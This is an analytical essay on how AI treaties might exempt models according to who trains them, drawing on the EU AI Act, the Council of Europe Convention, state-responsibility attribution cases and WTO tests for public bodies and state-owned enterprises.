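# Exempting AI models by who trains them: civil-military fusion, government contracting and the line between state and private developers

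## What an owner-based exemption is, and where AI agreements use one

An owner-based exemption is a treaty clause that frees an AI model from a rule because of who develops or owns it, regardless of its purpose. For example, a clause might exclude every model that a defence ministry trains. A use-based exemption frees a model or system because of what people use it for, whoever made it. Governments negotiating limits on AI have an obvious reason to want one or the other, since few will readily open military programmes to foreign inspectors. Older treaties on warships and state aircraft provide precedents.

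An owner-based exemption needs a test that separates state developers from private ones, which is difficult in AI. Private companies train most of the leading models, but governments buy from these companies, own shares in some, share computing sites with them and can direct their work in an emergency. Public institutes and government laboratories also train models.

### Why training has no fixed use

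A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. A training run is the computation that produces them. A program repeatedly feeds data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the weights slightly, often on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

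Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the run in which a model learns general patterns "prior to any task- or domain-specific adaptation". This definition matters to treaty drafters because the same weights may later help a tax office answer letters, a company write software, or an intelligence agency sort intercepted messages. The developer may have one of these uses in mind during pre-training, but that intention leaves no reliable trace in the computation and does not stop anyone from using the finished model for something else.

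Unlike a rule about using AI, a rule about training it has to apply before the training run starts, so its drafters need facts that are available by then. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance, so they limit it by the amount of computation instead. The developer's identity is also known early, since it appears on contracts and permits before any chip is switched on. Basing a rule on the developer's identity is also politically convenient, because a government can promise to restrain its companies without promising anything about its own programmes.

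The argument is weaker for later stages of training. If an air force trains a finished model further on classified targeting data, the purpose of that second run is fairly plain, and a use-based clause could apply to it. The purpose is hardest to tell in pre-training, where most proposed limits would apply.

### What "who trains it" can mean

One body may decide on a training run, another may pay for it and a third may carry out the computation. Suppose a defence ministry orders a general-purpose model, a state-owned investment fund pays, and a private company trains it on rented chips. This is a state model if the test is who decided on the run, but a private one if the test is who carried out the computation. If the test is who paid, a further rule is needed on whether the fund counts as the state. Now suppose a company plans a model and raises private capital, but runs the training on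 a government supercomputer. The model is private under the tests of decision and payment, but it may be a state model under the test of computation if operating the machine counts as carrying out the training.

Existing law does not settle on one of these. The European Union's AI Act places most duties on a "provider". The definition that accompanies *Article 2 Scope* (2024), the original text of the Act's scope article, covers any person, company, public authority or agency that develops a model or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. A ministry that orders a model and a company that trains one for itself can therefore both be providers, and the name on the product is much of what distinguishes them. That suits product regulation, where an authority mainly needs somebody to hold responsible. A limit on training that borrowed the definition would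 depend on a name the participants are free to choose, and on a sale or release that may never happen.

### The two directions

An owner-based exemption can cover either the state or companies. A treaty could cap commercial training but exempt government or military programmes, or it could restrict what government agencies and armed forces train but exempt companies.

Exempting state developers gives companies a reason to become state projects, at least on paper, while exempting private firms gives governments a reason to hand their programmes to contractors. Such relabelling changes the developer of record but does little to change who does the work. Which exemption a government prefers will probably depend on whether its strongest developers are state bodies or private companies. A government that relies on private companies and does not want to regulate them loses little by accepting limits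 on its own agencies, provided it can still buy what the companies make.

### The clauses in the EU and Council of Europe texts

The European Union's AI Act has a military exemption that depends on a system's purpose, not its owner. Paragraph 3 of *Article 2 Scope* excludes AI systems that organisations market, deploy or use "exclusively" for defence, national security or the military, no matter who does the work. It also preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the task. *Recital 24*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, specifies that the entity may be public or private. A defence contractor and a defence ministry doing the same military work therefore get the same treatment, and a ministry running an ordinary civilian system gets no exemption for being a ministry. The EU amended Article 2 in 2026 through a law known as the Digital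 Omnibus but left paragraph 3 unchanged.

The clause is a more limited precedent for training limits than it first seems. It covers "AI systems", meaning the products in which models operate, and does not mention general-purpose models, which the Act treats as a separate category. Because of the words "exclusively" and "where and in so far", a system with both military and civilian uses is exempt only for the military ones. Paragraph 8 separately exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The EU legislators could disregard ownership partly because their military exemption applies where a system already has a use to examine, so they did not have to decide what a general-purpose model is for while it is still being trained.

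Use-based exemptions can also have unclear boundaries. According to a post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, it is hard in practice to separate national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, which it covers. For example, a police force and an intelligence service may run the same system on the same data.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set two levels of duty in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under Article 3 of the text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024), each party must apply the Convention to AI activities of "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". For all other private actors, a party must only "address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the treaty's purpose. It must formally declare whether it will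 do this by applying the Convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration at any time.

This is a mild version of the second direction, in which the state carries the full duty and firms may carry a lighter one. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's scope to the setting in which states negotiated it. That is plausible, since human rights treaties have traditionally been promises by states about their own conduct. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) regretted that the compromise draft did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member states to accept full coverage of private actors when they ratified.

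Two further paragraphs limit the state's duties. Under the first, a party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these respect international law and democratic institutions. The second excludes matters of national defence altogether. Neither exemption depends on who carries out the work, so both are closer to the EU's use-based clause than to an exemption for armies as such. A welfare ministry, for example, has the full duty when it uses a system to screen benefit claims, but not when it works on a defence project. The Convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore hardly applies to an ordinary training run, whoever conducts it.

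The parties' declarations differ on how they will treat private actors. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces three of them in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors. The EU will do the same, through the AI Act, for those that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". A company could therefore face the treaty's full principles in Norway and looser requirements in Ukraine. If it acts on behalf of a public authority, however, the full duty applies in both countries. Much therefore depends on the meaning of "acting on their behalf", but the Convention's definitions article defines only "artificial intelligence system".

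None of this has yet been tested in practice, because the Convention was not in force in October 2026. *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl) explains that it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. In October 2026 the Dutch database showed one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and none by a member state. It listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China.

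### Proposals that would limit training itself

The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States goes much further than either text. It would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, by prohibiting training runs above a set amount of computation and requiring approval for smaller ones down to a second threshold. Its article on training has no owner-based exemption, so an army, a university and a start-up would face the same limit. Each party would promise not to conduct prohibited runs and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct them. A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same promise.

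Scher and colleagues allow exceptions for particular activities, including safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the head of the agreement's technical body considers safe. The last category is broad enough that the head could in principle use it to approve a government project, although the United States and China, as founding members of the governing council, could each veto the decision. In the sister text, such an exception would need a two-thirds vote of a council of fifteen. Both drafts therefore leave some room to favour a particular developer case by case, but other governments can block the decision.

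Because the agreement covers everyone, its inspection rules would apply to militaries too. For larger permitted runs, a party would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the training data, and inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The commentary lists classified data among the material that inspectors must protect from disclosure, so its drafters evidently expected some of these runs to involve state secrets. Many defence ministries would find such access very hard to accept. But for the drafters, exempting the state would defeat much of the agreement's purpose. They name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the main threats to the agreement, and a military exemption would make those projects legal.

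A rival proposal would cap computation for states and companies but exempt a Multinational AGI Consortium, a joint international project that alone would be trusted with the dangerous work. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.) This is a very pure owner-based exemption, because the same code on the same chips would be lawful for the consortium and a violation for anyone else.

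One objection to exempting an international consortium from a cap on training is that the risk does not depend on who trains. People who want a cap because humans could lose control of advanced AI argue that nobody yet knows how to build it safely, whether they work for a consortium, a company or an army. If the cap is low enough that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects and will ask why only the consortium may. If the cap is so high that nobody can be sure exceeding it is safe, the consortium should not exceed it either. Governments might also accept a cap that applies to everyone, but they are much less likely to accept one that a supposedly more responsible group may exceed on their behalf.

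This seems right for accidents and loss of control, but it is less convincing for other dangers. A single project without rivals has less reason to hurry, and the identity of a developer does affect who could steal a model or misuse it. But the absence of a race, good security and outside supervision are what help in those cases, and a treaty could require these directly of any developer. Scher and colleagues themselves list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, alongside a long record of success in making AI systems safe. The consortium's exemption, by contrast, would apply while the cap was still in force.

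### What a workable exemption has to satisfy

An exemption in a treaty between rivals should meet three conditions. Both sides must be able to apply it consistently, so that officials in Washington and Beijing would classify the same developer the same way. An outsider must be able to check the classification without relying on the word of the government that benefits. And the classification must stay correct throughout the training run and for as long as the treaty restricts the model.

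The first condition counts against vague terms. Scher and colleagues defend numerical limits because they prevent disputes over qualitative language, and cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The term "state developer" can't be measured in a comparable unit. Inside the EU, courts can settle what "exclusively" means for everyone, but two great powers are unlikely to submit a military programme to a common court. The second condition is hard for use-based clauses to meet at the training stage, because an inspector cannot observe a purpose. It is also hard for owner-based clauses to meet when the relevant facts are in confidential contracts or classified budgets. The Council of Europe's system of declarations would fit poorly here, since it lets each party choose how to treat its own companies and revise the choice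 later.

The third condition distinguishes ownership from the other facts a treaty might use. The number of operations in a training run is fixed once the run ends, but the developer's legal status can change the following week through a share sale, a new contract or an emergency order, even though the weights stay the same.

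## When international law treats a private developer's acts as the state's

International law has rules of attribution for deciding when an act counts as the act of a state, and the drafter of an owner-based exemption would naturally look to them for a test. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set them out in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper on designing AI agents to obey international agreements, notes that states and courts widely recognise them as an authoritative statement of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. A court might also consult the Articles to interpret the Council of Europe's undefined phrase "acting on their behalf".

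The Commission wrote these rules for lawsuits and diplomatic claims. A government that accuses another state of breaking an obligation must show that the act was that state's own, not just that of someone on its territory. By default, private conduct does not count as the state's. The Articles list the exceptions, and a state is not responsible for conduct outside that list unless it has agreed to be.

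### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Organs include ministries, courts, armies, police forces, provincial governments and town councils, whatever their rank or function. A ministry acts as the state even when it signs or breaks an ordinary commercial contract. Domestic law usually determines which bodies are organs, but a state is still responsible for a body that functions as one of its organs, even if its law denies the body that status. Under Article 7, the state is responsible for what an organ does in its official capacity, even if the organ exceeds its powers or disobeys orders.

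Two papers from October 2026, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, rely on Article 4 for AI systems that a state's own forces field. Both argue that it does not matter whether a person or a program carried out an action, because the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that current law may leave a "responsibility gap", in which the acts of a highly autonomous government agent might not be legally attributable to any state. It would close the gap by reading the existing Articles more broadly. This disagreement is about AI systems in use and matters less for a limit on training, since people in an identifiable organisation normally decide to start a training run.

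Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but are empowered by law to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". Their conduct counts as the state's only when they use that power. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, which acts for the state when it uses those powers but not when it sells tickets. A private security firm may also act for the state when it detains and disciplines prisoners under a contract to guard a prison.

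The size of a state's shareholding does not decide the matter under Article 5, and neither does the body's independence from ministers. The Commission left "governmental authority" without a precise definition because societies differ on what governments do. It pointed instead to the content of the powers, how and why the state conferred them, and how far the body must account to the government for using them. (World Trade Organization law has its own test for a "public body", which also looks at governmental authority.)

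### How much control is enough

Article 8 applies to private people and companies that act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct in dispute. Two international courts have disagreed about how much control this requires.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, set the strict test in *Nicaragua* in 1986. The United States had armed and paid the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua argued that this made everything the contras did an American act. The Court held the United States responsible for its own support and for operations such as the mining of Nicaraguan ports, which people paid by a US agency had carried out on its instructions. But it would not attribute the contras' own violations of humanitarian law to the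 United States without proof that the US government had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, the Court found that financing, organising and equipping a force, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole were not enough.

In 1999, the appeals chamber of the UN criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test in *Tadić*. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was accused of crimes in Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges required an international armed conflict, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. They held that "overall control" was enough. The state had to help plan and supervise military operations, as well as provide money and equipment, but it did not have to direct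 each operation. The judges applied this test only to organised groups with a hierarchy and still required specific instructions for individuals acting alone.

The ICJ returned to the question in *Bosnia v. Serbia* in 2007. Bosnia argued that Serbia was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys in July 1995. The Court first found that those forces were not Yugoslav organs in law, and did not depend on the Yugoslav state so completely that they should be treated as its organs. It then applied the effective control test and found no proof that the Yugoslav authorities had instructed or directed the massacre.

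The Court refused to use the overall control test for two reasons. It said that the criminal tribunal had not needed to rule on state responsibility, and that this looser test would make states responsible for too much conduct that was not their own. Cassese (2007), who had been one of the *Tadić* judges, examined both reasons later that year in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* and defended the test. A dissenting judge (ICJ, 2007) also preferred it for cases in which the state and the armed group share the aim of committing international crimes.

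A government should therefore expect the ICJ to apply the effective control test when deciding state responsibility. But all three cases were about armed groups, so applying them to AI companies is an analogy.

Precedents on companies are closer. International law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from its owner, unless the corporate form is a device for fraud or evasion. A tribunal that Iran and the United States set up to hear claims after the 1979 revolution followed this rule when Iran's national oil company seized another firm's property. It did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because the claimant had not proved that the state used its ownership to direct it. In other cases, the same tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to Iran, because the evidence showed that the state had used its ownership or control to bring about a particular result.

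### Conduct that a state adopts later

Under Article 11, a state can become responsible for private conduct by acknowledging it and adopting it as its own. The standard example is the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran. The ICJ did not treat the militants' initial seizure in 1979 as an act of the Iranian state. But Iran's leader Ayatollah Khomeini then announced a policy of keeping the embassy occupied and its staff hostage, and other Iranian authorities complied. The Court held that the policy and the compliance with it turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran.

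A state's general approval of a private developer's conduct does not make that conduct the state's, since governments often praise things they had no part in. The state must identify the conduct and clearly accept it as its own. The International Law Commission saw good reason to give such acceptance retroactive effect when it is unqualified.

### Four developers

Suppose a treaty caps the size of training runs, and four developers in the same country each exceed the cap.

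The easiest case is a laboratory inside the defence ministry. It is part of a state organ, so Article 4 makes its training run an act of the state, even if the minister had forbidden the run or the laboratory intended to sell the model as an ordinary chatbot.

Suppose parliament creates a national AI corporation by statute. The statute alone does not make the corporation's training run an act of the state. If the statute also gives the corporation power to license other developers, its licensing decisions fall under Article 5. Training a model probably does not, because private companies do the same work without any public powers. Similarly, a railway with its own police still sells tickets as a business. But the government might reply that building models for national defence is a governmental function in its own tradition, and a rival government would have no agreed definition to refute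 it with. If a minister ordered the corporation to carry out the run, Article 8 would apply and the run would be the state's.

A private company that trains a model to a government specification is harder to classify because much depends on the contract. If the specification calls for a run above the cap, the company has acted on the state's instructions and the run is attributable to the state. But the specification may set only a level of performance and let the company decide how much computation to use. A state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully, so a tribunal would ask whether exceeding the cap was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it. If nobody could have reached the required performance within the cap, the excess looks incidental. If officials effectively controlled the run,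 the state would be responsible even if the company ignored a particular instruction.

The remaining developer trains a model on its own initiative and sells the government access to it. Its training run is private even if the government is its largest customer, because under *Nicaragua* heavy dependence on a state does not amount to effective control. A supplier may also refuse the government's requests. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, recounts that the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's restrictions on the use of its Claude model in 2025, but that Anthropic refused when the Pentagon sought unrestricted use for any lawful military purpose in early 2026.

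The ministry's use of the purchased model is still an act of the state under Article 4, even if the model's training was private. Buying access does not amount to adopting the training run under Article 11. But if a government took over the model and declared the run its own, that might turn the run into a state act after the fact. An emergency order to the company could also bring its next run under Article 8.

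Replacing the effective control test with the overall control test would mainly affect the company working to a specification. If a ministry paid for the company's training programme and helped to plan and supervise it, the ministry might be responsible for every training run, even without proof that it had instructed the company to carry out each one. The ministry's laboratory would still be a state developer, and the company selling access would still be private.

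### Why the answers disappoint a treaty drafter

A court can reach these answers because it examines a completed act. Before a training run starts, the state may not yet have given the relevant instruction, and the officials who will direct the work may not arrive until halfway through it.

Attribution also applies to individual training runs rather than to the company as a whole. A company could train one model for a ministry as a state actor and later train another for its own customers as a private one, using the same staff and chips. If it pre-trains a model independently and then trains it further on a ministry's instructions, only the later stage is clearly attributable to the state. A treaty that exempted "state developers" would need a register of companies, but the rules of attribution only determine whether particular acts are the state's.

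Funding and ownership would be easier to check, since accounts and share registers record them, but neither is enough by itself to attribute a developer's acts to the state under Articles 5 or 8. The decisive evidence is usually an instruction, which in defence work may well be secret. Evidence is such a large problem in the related field of cyber operations that *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2025) has separate sections on the burden, standard, method and admissibility of proof.

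*Bosnia v. Serbia* shows how much secrecy can matter. Serbia produced edited records of its Supreme Defence Council, and the Court did not require the full versions. The dissenting judge thought the Court should have required them or, failing that, drawn inferences more freely. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* identifies a related problem inside states. A government can keep all the records that international attribution requires without showing them to its legislature or the public. A rival government would be even less likely to see them.

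The Articles are also poorly suited to stopping a government from relabelling private training runs as its own to use an exemption for state developers. The Commission wrote them to stop governments from disowning conduct for which they should answer. A domestic law that classifies a company as an organ is normally enough for Article 4, and a formal declaration may be enough for Article 11. Other governments could object that a purely nominal change was made in bad faith, but they would then have to argue about how that government is organised internally.

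If the treaty exempted private developers instead, the strict test in *Nicaragua* would help a government disown the work. A ministry could pay a contractor, equip it and describe the model it wanted, but let the company decide whether to exceed the cap. The other side would have to prove instruction or effective control without being able to obtain the documents it needed.

### Writing a different rule into the treaty

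States can still agree on a rule better suited to AI. Article 55 lets a special rule displace the general ones, and the Commission expressly accepted that a treaty may define "the state" differently for its own purposes. The UN Convention against Torture similarly sets its own test for whose acts count, instead of relying on the general rules of attribution. It covers torture by public officials and by others acting with their "consent or acquiescence".

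An AI treaty could therefore treat a developer as part of the state if it appears on an agreed list, or if public money pays for more than a stated share of a training run. It could also put the burden of proof on the government claiming an exemption, since that government has the documents. The drafters would have to make clear that their test replaces the general rules, because a special rule displaces them only where the two conflict or the parties evidently intended it to. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests naming registered AI agents or model families in the treaty to prevent later disputes over whether they are covered. It also warns that negotiating a whole new liability regime could delay an agreement. A developer's status could still change later, even under a precise test.

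The alternative is to make each state answerable for all the developers in its jurisdiction. International law often works this way already, because many of its duties fall only on states. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that private actors have no obligation under international human rights law to take precautions against existential threats from AI, so regulating them is left to governments. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that states have due diligence duties even where they did not control the private actor, and must take reasonable steps to stop AI agents on their territory from harming other states.

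*Bosnia v. Serbia* shows that a state can breach a duty to prevent acts that are not attributed to it. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) distinguishes the duty to prevent genocide from the duty not to commit it. The Court did not attribute the killings at Srebrenica to Serbia, but it held that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent them because it had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. Likewise, a government could be in breach for failing to stop a company's prohibited AI training run, even if it had never instructed the company. But such a duty requires only reasonable efforts, so a government that tried in earnest to stop the run and failed might not be responsible.

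Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty is stricter, making states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or non-governmental entities carry them out. States must also ensure that these activities comply with the treaty, and private ones require the "authorization and continuing supervision" of the appropriate state. If a private satellite operator breaks the treaty's rules, its government is responsible even though the operator is a company.

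Scher and colleagues' draft similarly has each party promise not to permit prohibited training by "any entity" within its jurisdiction. Under such a rule, inspectors do not have to find out whether a ministry gave secret instructions, because the government is responsible for the training run either way. Drafters would still have to decide which government is responsible. The Outer Space Treaty does not define "national activities" or "appropriate" state, and a company might have its headquarters in one country and train its model in a data centre in another. Drafters could make both countries responsible, which would be much simpler than deciding whether the company was acting for either government. But if the treaty also exempted state developers from the cap, it would again need a test of who is a state developer.

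## Trade-law tests for public bodies and state-owned enterprises

Trade law also includes tests for which companies count as part of the state. The leading cases on attribution were about armed groups, but the trade cases are about banks, steelmakers and other businesses, so they give a better idea of how a test for AI developers would work.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) restricts the subsidies its members may give. If its rules covered only ministries, a government could avoid them by subsidising an industry through a bank or steelworks it owns. The WTO's subsidies agreement therefore defines a subsidy as a financial contribution "by a government or any public body" that gives someone a benefit, but it does not define "public body".

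Suppose a Chinese steelmaker sells cheap steel to a pipe manufacturer, which exports its pipes to the United States. If the steelmaker is a public body, everything it does counts as the government's conduct, so the US Department of Commerce can treat the cheap steel as a government subsidy and impose a countervailing duty, an import tax that offsets the subsidy. If the steelmaker is private, Commerce must show that the Chinese government "entrusts or directs" it to supply the steel. Like the rule on state instructions in the law of attribution, this test requires proof about the particular conduct.

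### From majority ownership to governmental authority

China brought the leading case, DS379, against US duties on Chinese goods. The United States argued that a company is a public body if the government controls it through majority ownership. A WTO panel, which hears disputes first, agreed that any government-controlled entity is a public body. China appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing appeal tribunal. Other governments were divided, according to *The Appellate Body and the Meaning of "Public Body"* (2011). Argentina, Australia and Canada supported the panel, although Australia did not think majority ownership should be the only evidence of control. Saudi Arabia argued that a public body must also perform governmental functions.

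In *United States* (2011), the WTO Appellate Body rejected the panel's definition of a public body and held that a company qualifies only if it "possesses, exercises or is vested with governmental authority". Majority ownership is therefore not enough. A government need not grant this authority by statute, and evidence that it exercises "meaningful control" over a company and its conduct may also help prove that the company has this authority. The Appellate Body found that China's state-owned commercial banks met this standard.

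The United States tried again in DS436, a 2014 case about duties on Indian steel. It argued that a company is a public body if the government controls it so fully that the government can use the company's resources as its own. The Appellate Body ruled that such control and government ownership may be relevant evidence, but that neither defines a public body. Investigators must consider all of a company's relevant characteristics without giving undue weight to any one.

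DS437 concerned US duties on 17 kinds of Chinese goods, from solar panels to kitchen shelving. In 2014 a panel found that Commerce had classified Chinese companies as public bodies in 12 investigations solely because the government owned or controlled them. The United States did not appeal this finding, and Commerce reconsidered the 12 cases.

This time Commerce relied on a memorandum it had written in 2012 in response to DS379. In it, Commerce identified a governmental function in China's constitution, which requires the state to uphold the "socialist market economy" and preserve a leading role for the state sector. Commerce also listed signs that the government uses companies for this purpose, including its control over appointments and the presence of Communist Party committees inside companies. It therefore treated every Chinese company with full or controlling state ownership as a public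 body. A company with a significant state holding might also be a public body if it was subject to certain industrial plans, as might a company with little or no state ownership if the government exercised meaningful control over it. Commerce concluded that all the suppliers at issue in the 12 cases were public bodies.

### The Chinese and American objections

China challenged the new decisions, arguing that Commerce had to show a "clear logical connection" between a governmental function and the conduct in dispute, which was selling steel and other inputs. China saw no sense in attributing a sale to the government if it was unrelated to any governmental authority the company held. It also cited Article 5 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers a company's conduct only when the company is using public powers. The objection is serious because upholding the socialist market economy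 is such a broad function that almost any state-owned company in China could be said to perform it.

The United States replied that the entity has to be governmental, not the particular transaction. Otherwise, a state body could escape the subsidy rules whenever it acted outside its usual functions. Australia added that investigators could not practically prove a connection to a governmental function for every transaction.

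In *United States* (2019), the WTO Appellate Body ruled against China on this point, holding that investigators should examine a company's core characteristics and its relationship with the government, and need not connect each transaction to a governmental function. But it also rejected a US request to define a public body as any entity the government meaningfully controls. Unlike Article 5, this test classifies the whole company, so an AI treaty using it would need one decision for each developer rather than one for each training run.

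One of the three members who heard the case agreed that China's challenge should fail but criticised the definition of a public body. The member wrote in a separate opinion that the WTO Appellate Body had "locked in a flawed interpretation" in 2011 and made it more confusing each time it tried to work around the problem. All the governments in the case claimed that their positions fitted the definition, even though China and the United States sharply disagreed about its meaning. The member would have let investigators classify a company as a public body whenever the government can control it or its conduct.

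American critics object that the authority test lets state-controlled companies avoid being treated as public bodies. David Gantz argues that it excludes many companies that governments effectively control and heavily subsidise, according to Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*. An article on the website of WITA, a Washington trade association, quotes at length another argument, based on the word "public". The argument is that dictionaries define "public" partly as belonging to the community, that a community can control a company that belongs to it, and that the definitions do not also require the company to have governmental authority.

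The outcome of DS437 weakens the objection that companies escape the authority test, since Commerce used that test to classify every supplier as a public body. But Commerce needed a long study of China's political system to do so. China also did not answer its questionnaire in seven of the 12 investigations, so Commerce chose unfavourable facts from the information it already had. It might not have won every case against a government that supplied full records.

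The Appellate Body never had a chance to clarify the test further. It needed three members to hear an appeal, and the terms of two of its last three were due to expire on 10 December 2019, a deadline mentioned in another WITA article. Pahis (2024) reports in *Appeals after the Appellate Body* that it had heard no appeals since 2019. In February 2020, the US Trade Representative complained in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* that the Appellate Body's rulings had added to American obligations without authority.

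### Tests based on shares, votes and board seats

Some newer trade agreements avoid the term "public body" in their chapters on state-owned enterprises and define these companies mainly by percentages. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade agreement among countries around the Pacific and, more recently, the United Kingdom, uses the definition in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*. Under Article 17.1, a company that mainly carries on commercial activities is state-owned if a government meets any of these conditions:

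- It directly owns more than 50% of the share capital.
- It controls more than 50% of the votes through ownership interests.
- It has the power to appoint a majority of the board.

The USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, uses a broader definition. Article 22.1 also counts shares that a government holds indirectly through other state enterprises, and it covers companies that a government has the power to control through any other ownership interest, including a minority one (International Trade Administration, *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies*, 2023). Under a footnote, the government must be able to "determine or direct important matters affecting the enterprise", such as major spending, new share issues or a merger. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders do not count.

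Gantz calls the USMCA conditions "bright-line rules" and prefers them to the WTO's vague term. That is fair for the conditions on majority shares, votes and board appointments. But when a government has only a minority holding, the footnote requires officials to consider all relevant legal and factual elements case by case, which brings back much of the judgement that percentages were meant to avoid.

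Both definitions would need changes before an AI treaty could use them. The USMCA does not count non-profit or cost-recovery work as commercial activity, so a state-funded institute that gives its models away might not qualify as a state-owned enterprise. Its main duties also do not apply to a company whose commercial revenue fell below a threshold, initially 175 million Special Drawing Rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), in any of the previous three financial years. A young AI company could spend heavily on training long before its revenue reached that level.

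### One company under each test

Suppose a state investment fund holds 30% of the shares and votes in an AI company. The fund appoints two of the seven directors and can veto some of the company's decisions.

Under the CPTPP, this company is private because the fund has well under half of the shares and votes and cannot appoint a majority of the board. Anyone with the share register and articles of association could check this in an afternoon.

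Under the USMCA, whether the company is state-owned depends on what the fund can veto and where the veto comes from. If the fund can only block changes that would dilute its shares, the veto is probably an ordinary minority protection and the company is private. If the fund can block any large purchase of computing power, it has influence over major spending and the company might be state-owned. Even then, the company could argue that a power to stop a decision is not a power to "determine or direct" it. If the veto comes from a statute or a supply contract, it may not count, because the government's power must come through an ownership interest.

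The WTO test could produce either answer. Investigators would have to study how the fund uses its veto, how the government directs the AI sector and what counts as a governmental function in that country. Under Commerce's approach, a 30% holding combined with a relevant industrial plan might be enough. A government could object that training chatbots is ordinary business and that a 30% shareholder has no governmental authority to confer. Under the separate opinion's control test, investigators would not have to settle the question of governmental authority, but they would still have to decide whether a veto amounts to control.

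The CPTPP's percentages take much less work to apply than the WTO test, but they are also easier to avoid. A government with 51% of a company could sell 2%, give up its majority on the board and keep a veto that gives it nearly the same influence. A government could also buy another 21% of the imaginary company to bring it within an exemption for state developers, without having to replace any engineers or change what the company trains. The WTO test is harder to avoid in this way because investigators can look beyond the shareholding, but a government can still exploit the test's vague definition by disputing how much weight each piece of evidence deserves.

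Percentage tests also misclassify some companies. The CPTPP still classifies the company as private if the fund uses its veto to decide which models the company trains, and it classifies a company as state-owned if a government owns 60% but leaves every decision to independent managers. The WTO test could classify both correctly if investigators had all the facts, but they rarely will, and two honest investigators may disagree even when they do. Its error rate is therefore hard to estimate. A percentage test is probably better for a treaty between rivals, since both sides would at least reach the same answer from the same records. However, a government could predict the test's mistakes and structure a company to take advantage of them.

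### What carries over to an AI treaty

WTO members have litigated the boundary between state and private bodies since at least 2001, when a panel considered it in a dispute over export restraints. They have not settled it, even though they had a standing appeal tribunal for most of that time. An AI treaty between the United States and China would probably have no such tribunal, and the disputes would concern military programmes rather than cheap steel.

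The United States and China might also have to exchange positions. In subsidy cases, the United States gains by classifying Chinese companies as part of the state, and China gains by denying it. If an AI treaty exempted state developers, China would gain by claiming that its companies are part of the state, and it could quote Commerce's memorandum in support. The United States would then have reason to insist on a narrow definition. Such a reversal has some precedent. In DS437, China accused the United States of having argued in the Indian steel case for the interpretation it now opposed, and the United States denied the accusation.

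The analogy between trade law and an AI treaty is limited because the treaty would need an answer before a training run began. A subsidy investigation usually concerns money a government has already paid or goods a company has already sold, and the dispute can last years. Commerce made its original decision on Chinese solar panels in October 2012, and the Appellate Body ruled on the revised version in July 2019. If investigators make a mistake, the importing country can change the duty, but a ruling made after a training run could not undo what the developer had learned from it.

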